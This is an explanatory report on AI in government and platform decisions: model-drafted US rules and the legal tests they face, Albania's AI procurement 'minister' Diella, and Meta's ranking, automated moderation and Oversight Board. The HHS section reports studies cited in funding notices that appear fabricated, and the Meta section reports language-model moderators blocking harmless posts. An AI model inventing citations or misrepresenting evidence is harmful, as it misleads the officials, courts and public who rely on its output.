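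Ascher's main principle is that an agency should not use a model for a task if checking the output takes about as much effort as doing the task. A lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision. Checking that the rule is consistent with all relevant decisions is much harder, because the lawyer has to search for cases the model missed.

Suppose a rule takes staff 1,000 hours to write by hand, and a model does 90% of the work, the top of the range DOT's presenter gave. Staff would still spend 100 hours on the rest, plus time checking the model's share.

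| Time to check a piece of work, compared with doing it | Hours spent checking | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (no checking) | 0 | 100 |
| One tenth | 90 | 190 |
| Half | 450 | 550 |
| The same | 900 | 1,000 |

If the model does a share *s* of the work, and checking that share takes a fraction *c* of the time staff would need to do it themselves, the job takes (1 − *s*) + *s* × *c* of the original time. In this example, DOGE's promised saving of 93% would be impossible even if nobody checked anything, because the staff's own tenth of the work takes longer than the 70 hours allowed. The savings officials announce may therefore depend largely on how little checking they plan to do.

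Nobody knows *c* for a whole rulemaking, and it will vary from task to task. Skerry believes that checking the evidence a model collected, and finding what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts collect the evidence themselves, but offers no measurements to support this. To find out for comments, Ascher suggests running a model on the comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with those the agency wrote at the time.

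### When an AI-drafted rule fails in court

Using a model to draft part of a rule does not by itself make the rule unlawful. The simplest way for such a rule to fail is through errors in the text. If the draft cites a nonexistent study, omits important evidence or repeats an official's mistaken assumption, the agency's explanation may contradict the record, just as it would if an employee had made the mistake.

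Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that the law also governs how agencies make decisions. Courts have long required agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods. On this reasoning, an agency that relies on a language model must explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. The APA also requires agencies to act after "consideration" of what the public has submitted, and an official who approves a model's proposal after 12 minutes has hardly considered those submissions. Ascher and Lewis quote an appeals court that insisted responsibility for policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer".

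They also suggest that a model might be unable to keep an open mind. Due process can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed" on an important issue, and a prompt could effectively decide the answer before the first comment arrives. They concede that they know of no one who has met this standard against a human official, so it is a weak basis for a lawsuit.

Courts have yet to settle whether an agency has to explain its use of AI, and the answer may depend on which older practice a court thinks it resembles. A court that compares a language model to a mathematical model will expect the agency to explain the method. Ascher's own comparison to a junior lawyer supports the opposite conclusion, because agencies have never had to disclose which junior lawyer wrote a preamble or how a supervisor checked it. How the agency uses the output seems a better test than the type of software.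 If an agency relies on a model's summary of 50,000 comments as evidence of what the public submitted, it should have to defend the summary as it would a statistical estimate. If a model only suggests wording that an official then checks against the evidence, a court can judge the wording on its merits.

Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and acknowledge that an agency may never delegate as completely as DOGE proposed. A former general counsel of DOGE has written that lawyers and policy experts still have substantial work to do after using the available AI tools.

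### The presumption of regularity

To argue that an agency used AI improperly, a person must first know that it used AI. Dooling points out in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog that readers may be unable to recognise AI-generated text, and that the public has never known who writes what in a regulation because employees are anonymous and contractors or outside interests sometimes supply the language.

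Courts have tolerated this partly because of the presumption of regularity, under which they assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable when people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules. Contractors weakened that assumption, and AI "undermines it completely". Claimants now need evidence of improper use to overcome the presumption, but usually can't get that evidence until they have overcome it. The humanities grantees were able to do so after the judge found the government's account of its decision incomplete, but an agency with a more complete record might never have to reveal its prompts.

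Dooling may overstate the effect on control, since an official who rewrites a model's draft sentence by sentence has more control than one who signs a contractor's text without reading it. But the public can't tell which of these an official has done.

### The health department's missing studies

In summer 2026, fabricated citations gave plaintiffs a rare sign that an agency had used AI. The case concerned the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, through which Congress funds sex education that is medically accurate and either proven effective or being tested. On 23 June the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new funding notices, which invite applications and set their terms. The notices required grantees to teach abstinence and "body literacy" and to avoid content that "normalizes" teenage sexual activity. Three days later HHS ended most of the existing grants. Although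 the notices were not regulations, they had to meet the same test of reasoned decision-making.

Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education organisation sued. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), one of their lawyers describes how a legal assistant looked for the seven articles that HHS cited, first with Google and then in the journals' archives and on the researchers' own publication lists. The assistant found two of the seven exactly as cited. These are the results for the other five:

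| Article cited by HHS | Where HHS said it appeared | What the assistant found |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, on causes of unintended pregnancy | *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012, pages 1–8 | No such article; the printed articles in that issue begin at page 388 |
| Klaus, on abstinence and teenage fertility awareness | Life Issues Institute, 2004 | No such article |
| Polis and Zabin, on fertility knowledge and pregnancy risk | *Contraception*, 2012 | An article with a similar title in another journal |
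| Manhart and others, on overlapping sexual relationships "among adolescents" | *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | An article with a similar title in another journal, about adults aged 18 to 39 |
| Sinai and others, on fertility awareness methods | *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | An article with a similar title in another journal |

HHS cited the Sinai article to support its claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviews how well family planning methods work. The plaintiffs inferred that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), they wrote that HHS had not defended the citations. HHS argued instead that the court lacked jurisdiction and that a full review would later show that its decision was reasonable.

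On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until a final ruling, to the extent set out in his opinion (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). A press release from Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs, quotes him as writing that HHS had cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, "a hallmark of AI generated citations" (*Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*). HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reports that he counted two articles that appeared invented and three that were not in the journals named, which matches the assistant's search.

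In these passages Cooper describes a typical sign of AI use but does not find that HHS used AI. He called the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" mainly because HHS had not explained its new conditions, Congress had intended to fund a range of approaches, and HHS had not rebutted evidence that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective. The policy would probably have faced legal problems even if its citations had been accurate. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) is misleading because the order blocks a grant policy and does not restrict the use of AI.

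The ruling also gave the plaintiffs less than HealthDay's title suggests. In Public Citizen's press release, the director of the sex education organisation said that communities were still without the programmes whose grants HHS had ended. The plaintiffs asked the court on 2 September to hold the funds, and the parties were still arguing about this two weeks later, according to a list of filings kept by Georgetown Law.

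The plaintiffs had only seven citations to check. A long safety rule may have hundreds, and its errors may be in the engineering or legal analysis, where a legal assistant could not find them with a search engine. As models improve, they will probably invent fewer references. This will improve the documents but also remove one of the few signs that a model wrote them.

### Disclosure, prompts, review capacity and a ban

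Skerry wants agencies to disclose when and how they use AI in a rulemaking, name the system, and label documents that a model wrote wholly or partly. An entry for a drafting tool in an agency's yearly AI inventory does not show which rules staff wrote with it. Disclosure for each rule would solve much of the problem Dooling describes. But a general label will be uninformative once most staff use a chatbot to tidy their sentences, because every rule will carry it. The agency would therefore need to state which tasks the model did and who checked them. An agency could also leave the label off, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

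Keeping the prompts would provide better evidence. A request for the strongest arguments for repealing a rule will produce a persuasive case even if repeal is unwise, so Ascher wants the officials who review a draft to see the prompts behind it. Ascher proposes this for review inside the agency and does not suggest that courts should enforce it. Giving prompts to a court would be more controversial, because agencies usually keep internal drafts private so that staff can speak freely. As a compromise, agencies could store the prompts for every rule and release them only when a court has reason to doubt the agency's account.

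Neither measure helps if nobody has time to read the drafts. Ascher therefore argues that an agency should produce no more AI-generated text than its staff can properly review, with extra checks by senior staff where a mistake could do serious harm. This conflicts with DOT's plan to produce more rules with fewer people. It would also limit how many additional proposals OIRA, the courts and members of the public who want to comment have to read. But the limit is hard to enforce, because an agency can always claim that its staff had enough time, and a court that reviews one rule at a time will not see how many others the same official had to review.

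Public Citizen would prefer that agencies not use AI in rulemaking at all. Because the government already uses AI and is unlikely to stop, Skerry suggests disclosure, testing before use and continuous human monitoring to reduce the harm. One argument for a ban is that models make mistakes, which will weaken as they improve. Another is that writing a rule requires moral judgments, such as how much clean air is worth, which officials should make themselves, and this objection applies however accurate the models become.

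A complete ban would also rule out harmless uses, such as finding wrong cross-references, and would be as hard to enforce as a duty to disclose. A narrower ban would fit the moral argument better. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but considers policy decisions "human terrain". An agency could follow this by having a named official decide what a rule should require and write down the main reasons before anyone asks a model for a draft. That would take longer than 20 minutes, but the official would have to think through the decision before seeing a polished argument for it.

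## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella and said it would end corruption in public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. More than a year later, there is no evidence that Diella has decided a tender.

### From chatbot to minister

Diella, Albanian for "sun", started on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. The first version answered citizens' questions and guided them through the services step by step, according to Anliker, a reporter for the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. A few months later Diella got a talking avatar, a woman in the traditional dress of northern Albania. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital systems, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI,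 according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

On 11 September 2025 Rama presented his fourth-term cabinet to his Socialist Party, with Diella as minister for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes Diella's main task as overseeing tenders by "independently and objectively assessing each submission". Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

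The presidential decree that gave Rama his new term also made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella (Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025)). When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post (CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025)). Days later he approved a 16-person cabinet that did not include Diella.

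DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires all cabinet members to be natural persons. Legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister "has no basis in Albania's constitution", because a minister has to answer to citizens and an algorithm cannot. He added that Albanian law does not define who is accountable for what an AI system does. The decree partly fills that gap by naming Rama as the accountable person. This is better for accountability than a real AI minister would be, but it also puts a supposedly neutral system under the head of the government whose contracts it would monitor.

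On 18 September Rama had a speech by Diella played on the screens in parliament, which included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members, who disputed the result of the May election, banged on their desks and walked out. The speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, called Diella a distraction because the opposition "found itself debating an avatar" instead of the government's programme. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants for the Socialist Party's members of parliament, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). Giving the assistants to one party makes it hard to present the system as impartial.

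### What Diella does in procurement

In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella played a real part in decisions. The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, called it "just a chatbot", and in February 2026 he told DW there was still no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

The government's own timetable also suggests that Diella has not decided any tenders. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the aim was to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027 (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*), so AI was probably not yet part of the process.

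Rama presented a new procurement model in a November 2026 speech, which the government's Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. A central body will buy on behalf of ministries, with advice from UNOPS, the United Nations' procurement agency. Diella will keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. It will also oversee how officials write technical specifications, calculate price ceilings, and examine and evaluate bids. Rama said the government was ready to start building the electronic system for this. He also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni" (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

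According to the press office's summary, technology will support every step but "decision-making will remain human". Under the first announcement, Diella was to assess each bid independently. The new plan uses Diella in more stages of a tender but gives it less authority in each.

How much power Diella has depends on what "oversee" means. Diella might send a warning that an official can ignore, or it might block a tender until someone senior overrides it. In Allegheny County, the risk score had its strongest effect where staff needed permission to depart from the default, although people made every decision there too. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that the government has promised to make Diella's decisions auditable, but that by August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

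### Testing the incorruptible machine

The rationale for the appointment is that software has no personal finances or relatives that could benefit from corruption. Rama described Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism (Tirana Times, 2025). The avatar's speech included the claim that it had "no personal ambition or interests" (Global Finance).

The theory has some support in ordinary anticorruption policy. A bribe pays an official to use their discretion in the briber's favor, so an official with less discretion has less to sell. Ceva and Jiménez (2022), in *Automating anticorruption?*, point out that a 2003 United Nations guide lists regulating officials' discretion among the key reforms against corruption, and that automating a decision follows the same logic.

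Using software to score bids prevents bribery at that step, because nobody can pay a program for a better score. But people supply many of the things the program takes as given, and a company only has to bribe one of those people.

Suppose two companies bid for a contract and a program scores them on price and experience. The better bid on each measure gets 100 points, and the other gets proportionally fewer.

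| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €2.0 million | €2.5 million |
| Similar projects completed | 4 | 8 |
| Price score | 100 | 80 |
| Experience score | 50 | 100 |
| Total if price counts for 80% | **90** | 84 |
| Total if price counts for 60% | 80 | **88** |

Company A wins if price counts for more than about 71% of the total. An official who can guess what both companies will offer can therefore make B win, at an extra cost of €500,000, by choosing a lower weight for price. The program will then correctly calculate that B won. The weight does not prove that anyone cheated, because there are honest reasons to pay more for experience. Somebody has to make the political decision of how much more to pay before the program can start.

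The evaluation criteria are one of several places where a person can rig a tender:

| What someone can rig | How | Diella's role in the November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Require something that only one company can supply | Oversees them |
| Price ceiling | Set it far above the real cost, so that the winner can overcharge | Oversees the calculation |
| Evaluation criteria | Give most weight to the favoured company's strengths | Oversees the method of evaluation |
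| Scoring of bids | Mark the favoured company generously | Oversees it, but people decide |
| Data | Alter a register, or leave a rival's record out of date | Depends on the registers |
| The system itself | Change its instructions or its output | Depends on the people who run it |
| Rival bidders | Threaten them until they withdraw | No specific role |
| The contract after the award | Pay inflated or false invoices | No specific role |

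Software could be useful in the first four rows. A program can compare a specification or a price ceiling with thousands of earlier ones and flag unusual ones faster than an auditor can. Ceva and Jiménez describe such a system in Ukraine, where all public tenders run through an open platform, Prozorro, and the campaign group Transparency International Ukraine trained a model, Dozorro, on 3,500 tenders that experts had labelled as risky or not. The group can report suspicious cases to the authorities. The important difference from Albania is that an organisation outside the government runs the model and anyone can see the data.

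The data and the system are harder to protect, because Diella provides no check on the people who control it. If it uses a language model to read bids, a company might also find wording that gets its bid a better assessment, which would cost less than a bribe.

Rama's own figures suggest that changes to law and procedure can improve procurement a lot without AI. Direct negotiation with a company, without a public notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year. He also said that only 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. The single-bidder figure is weaker evidence of honesty, because an official can write a specification to suit one company and still receive bids from others that have no chance.

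### The investigation into AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special anticorruption prosecutors (SPAK) carried out an operation against an alleged criminal network at the top of AKSHI. Tirana Times reports that eight people faced restrictions and the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a group that manipulated tenders. They accuse two other people of creating the group and using violence and hostage-taking, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*.

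IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

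These are allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two company owners, but had indicted none of them. In October the High Court replaced the director's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month, while the investigation continued (Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*). The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and nobody has shown that the accused tampered with Diella.

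The case still bears on Rama's theory, because the alleged methods mostly avoid the step he first gave to Diella. Prosecutors suspect that the criteria in several large tenders favoured particular companies (Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*). *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, a post on the blog The Albanian Mechanism, quotes one of the accused as saying of a tender's value, "The project is 2 million, we'll make it 4". It also alleges that a company with no real business took out the surplus through false invoices. If these accounts are true, even an honest evaluator would have approved inflated contracts, and the entrepreneur's appeals would have been a better safeguard.

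In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, of manipulating the procurement of a €190 million road tunnel (International IDEA's *Albania* (2025)). Whatever the courts decide, it will be hard to convince anyone that a system is independent when it is accountable only to the prime minister and runs on the servers of an agency under investigation.

### Officials who answer to one another

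Ceva and Jiménez think that anticorruption policy relies too much on catching people who break rules. In their example, an officer at a public job centre has to contact candidates for an interpreter post. The officer picks a qualified acquaintance who owes the officer money, so that the salary will repay the debt. This may break no rule, and the public gets a competent interpreter. It is still corrupt, because the officer could not defend the reason to colleagues as part of the job, and the officer's manager could not explain the choice in a report.

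They call the missing relation office accountability. Each official owes the others a justification for how they use the powers of their post, and together they are responsible for correcting the institution when it goes wrong. This requires some discretion, since an official who only applies rules has nothing to justify.

Automation can weaken office accountability by making decisions opaque. The model may be too complex to follow, a supplier may keep it secret, or officials may lack the training to question it. Automation can also make officials less inclined to take responsibility for a process that seems to run by itself. Ceva and Jiménez illustrate this with MiDAS, the system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. Before MiDAS, officers interviewed claimants and could clear up misunderstandings. Between 2013 and 2015, the system wrongly flagged more than 34,000 people,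 and about 90% of its fraud findings were inaccurate. Officers struggled to find and correct the mistakes, and gradually lost the ability to explain what their agency was doing.

An Albanian official could end up in the same position. If a colleague asks why a specification requires eight completed projects, the official could answer "Diella approved it", and the colleague may stop asking without having learned the reason. To prevent this, Albania could require the official who signs a specification to justify each unusual requirement in writing before Diella checks it.

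Office accountability has its own weakness because it depends on honest colleagues. If prosecutors are right about AKSHI, its director and deputy director were in the same scheme, and a junior employee who asked them for reasons would have been asking participants in it. Ceva and Jiménez offer office accountability as an addition to law enforcement, and Albania appears to need both. So far, prosecutors, rather than colleagues or software, have brought the suspicions about AKSHI to light.

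### What citizens accept

In the UK survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, people felt less in control when AI did the government's work, and the size of the effect depended on what they read about AI. The researchers analysed answers from 1,198 members of an online panel, selected to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read three scenarios. The researchers randomly varied whether officials or AI did the work in each scenario, and whether the text mentioned only the benefits of AI or added a paragraph about one risk. After each scenario, participants rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

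| Version of the scenario | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, but people may be unable to challenge decisions | 5.36 |
| The same, but the state comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but nobody can properly assess the system | 5.43 |

The share of people who felt a loss of control (scoring above the midpoint) was 45.4% when officials did the work and 81.6% when the text described dependence on AI. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

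When participants read only about benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Part of that gain may come from how trust was measured, because one of the two questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make it more efficient. The share who wanted still more AI fell to 23%, about half its level when officials did the work. Wuttke and colleagues read this as a sign that the scenario had largely met the demand for AI, but some participants may simply have disliked the scenario.

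The large effects of the risk paragraphs are also hard to interpret because only the AI scenarios contained bad news. The experiment therefore cannot separate a dislike of AI from the effect of reading about something going wrong. A paragraph about officials who take bribes might have lowered trust in them as well. For Albania, the relevant comparison is between AI and officials suspected of corruption, because Rama is offering Diella to people who already distrust their officials. They may be willing to give up more control than the British participants were, although this may change once they ask who controls Diella.

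## Meta's ranking and moderation systems and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, uses software to order the posts in each user's feed and remove posts that appear to break the company's rules. These decisions take effect without anyone's approval, as Albania's government first announced that Diella's would.

Ranking and moderation both involve political decisions. Ranking divides users' attention among parties, newspapers, charities and neighbours, who all want more of it. Moderation requires someone to decide when an insult becomes hate speech, and how much harmless satire may be removed in error to catch more threats. Meta makes these choices for billions of people, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholders' votes.

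### How a feed gets its order

When someone opens Facebook, software collects the posts it could show and estimates how likely that person is to react to each one in various ways, such as liking it, commenting or sharing it. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The real formula has many more terms, but two are enough to show what the weights do. Suppose post X is a holiday photo and post Y is a complaint about a new housing estate.

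| | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 4% |
| Score if a comment counts as much as a like | **0.11** | 0.08 |
| Score if a comment counts fifteen times as much | 0.25 | **0.64** |

Both rows of scores use the same predictions, but Y ranks above X once a comment counts for more than two likes. The weight given to comments reflects how much the company values discussion compared with approval. Comments are only a proxy for discussion, since a quarrel between strangers can produce more of them than a friendly conversation.

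### The 2018 weights and the 2020 experiments

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later leaked internal documents that showed how the ranking weighted different interactions, and The Wall Street Journal reported on them in 2021. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty.

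According to those documents, political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacking opponents, because attacks drew more reactions. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone, so these claims are weak evidence of how much the weights mattered. Facebook later cut some of the weights. The Washington Post reported that an angry-face reaction had once counted for five likes and that Facebook reduced its weight to zero in September 2020. Company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and violent content and were no less active.

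Academic researchers working with Meta tested feeds more rigorously during the 2020 US election. Guess and co-authors (*Science*, 2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some users had a chronological feed while the others kept the normal ranking. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political views and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed users less content from like-minded sources, also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

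These results count against the claim that ranking makes individual users more extreme within a few months. They are little help in judging the Polish party's complaint, because the experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so parties had no reason to write differently for them. Bagchi and co-authors pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the "normal" ranking in the study was not the usual one.

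A later experiment did find an effect. During the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and co-authors used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of about 1,200 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter. Over ten days, seeing fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms made volunteers about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more such posts made them colder. The change was small, but the researchers targeted one type of post instead of replacing the whole ranking.

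### How software removes a post

Moderation uses classifiers, machine-learning systems that score how likely a post is to belong to a category such as hate speech or fraud. Software then applies thresholds to the score. It can remove a post with a very high score immediately, and it can send one with a middling score to a human reviewer or show it to fewer people. It leaves posts with lower scores alone unless a user reports them.

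Meta also keeps banks of images that its staff have judged to break the rules, and software removes anything that matches. This saves a lot of repeated work but also repeats mistakes. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes how a Colombian political cartoon about police brutality ended up in one of these banks. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, found in 2022 that 215 people had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them had won. Each successful appeal reversed only one removal, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

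### The change of policy in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of Community Notes, loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stop suppressing political content in feeds. It would limit its automated searches mainly to illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on user reports for lesser ones. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, and that Meta would require a much higher level of confidence before its software removed a post.

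When Meta changed its moderation thresholds, Zuckerberg said in a video that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but that fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts. Few of the officials in the earlier cases stated the trade-off so plainly. But users had no vote on the changes, and the Oversight Board later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure.

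Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States then fell. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop at half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that a company that looks for fewer violations will naturally make fewer wrong removals. Figures in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* support this objection. Spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, and removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018.

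An invented example shows how the headline figures can improve while more harmful posts stay up:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct removals | 850 | 372 |
| Wrong removals | 150 | 28 |
| Share of removals that are correct (precision) | 85% | 93% |

The higher threshold cuts mistakes by 81% and raises precision, but it leaves up 478 rule-breaking posts that the lower threshold would have removed. Whether this is an improvement depends on what those posts contained. In its second-quarter report, Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and it then took steps to limit the rise. It reported little change in how often users saw most other kinds of harmful content.

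Later in 2025 Meta began publishing worldwide precision figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was still wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in late 2025.

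Meta prefers to express its errors as a share of all posts, and by that measure it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000. But users produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and one in 1,000 of 200 billion posts would be 200 million wrong removals. Meta also judges by its own rules which removals were correct, so precision, the share of removals that were correct, can't show whether those rules are fair. Precision also leaves out the violations that the systems miss.

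### Replacing reviewers with language models

Since the change of policy, Meta has been handing more of the remaining human work to AI, including risk reviews of its own products. Before Meta launched a feature or changed an algorithm, staff used to assess whether it might invade privacy, endanger children or spread falsehoods. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) report, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision that lists the risks and what to do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. It can ask for a human review, but this is no longer the default.

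Meta told the reporters that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit the results, but the documents show that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly by how fast they launch. This gives the people who now decide whether to request a closer review a reason to avoid requesting one.

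In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much content enforcement over the next few years and that it would use fewer outside contractors. Contractors such as Accenture supply many of its human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still write the rules, make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, and handle reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company will switch to an AI system only if it consistently outperforms existing methods in all of the company's tests. These tests compare the system's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers.

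According to the Financial Times, as summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of all requests for human review by June, and Meta planned for them to do 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of the year. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked harmless posts, and that there were too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this criticism and denies that its main aim is to help pay for its investments in AI.

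Meta's moderation results are strongest for violations that hardly anyone defends. Its newer systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports about fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. Political speech is harder to moderate because people disagree about the right decision, and a model that matches Meta's best reviewers has only learned to apply Meta's judgment consistently.

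The models learned partly from decisions that human reviewers made on appeal. If Meta keeps far fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new human judgments for training and testing the models.

### How the Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board has taken cases since 2020. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes it as an independent body of 21 human rights experts from around the world. Users who have lost an appeal within Meta can ask the Board to take their case, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board accepts few of them, mostly those that raise wider questions.

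The Oversight Board decides whether Meta should have removed a post or left it up. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of decision: standard decisions, which involve a full review, summary decisions, for cases in which Meta has already reversed its own decision, and expedited decisions, for emergencies. All three bind Meta. The Board can also recommend changes to rules and systems, and publish opinions on general policy. Meta must respond publicly to the recommendations but may refuse them.

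Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given, but it can stop giving more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 Meta added enough to keep the Board running through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts this addition at $13 million, less than half the earlier annual minimum. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, from unnamed sources, that Meta cut funding significantly in 2026, has signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and may then stop funding the Board. The Board's staff were expecting layoffs, and one option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to serve other platforms.

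### What the Board has changed

The usual measure of the Board's influence is how many of its recommendations Meta adopts. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and classes 74% as implemented, in progress or things Meta says it already did. Meta's own figure is 80% of 326 by the end of 2025, but this includes recommendations it had only agreed to explore. MediaPost therefore overstates adoption when it reports that Meta implemented about 75%.

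The appendix to Meta's report on the Board for the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and 2 would get no further updates. "Complete" doesn't always mean that outsiders can see the result. An earlier appendix covers cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts extra human review before Meta acts against them. Meta marked a recommendation as complete that dealt with how outside partners nominate accounts, but said it could not share how many accounts had joined.

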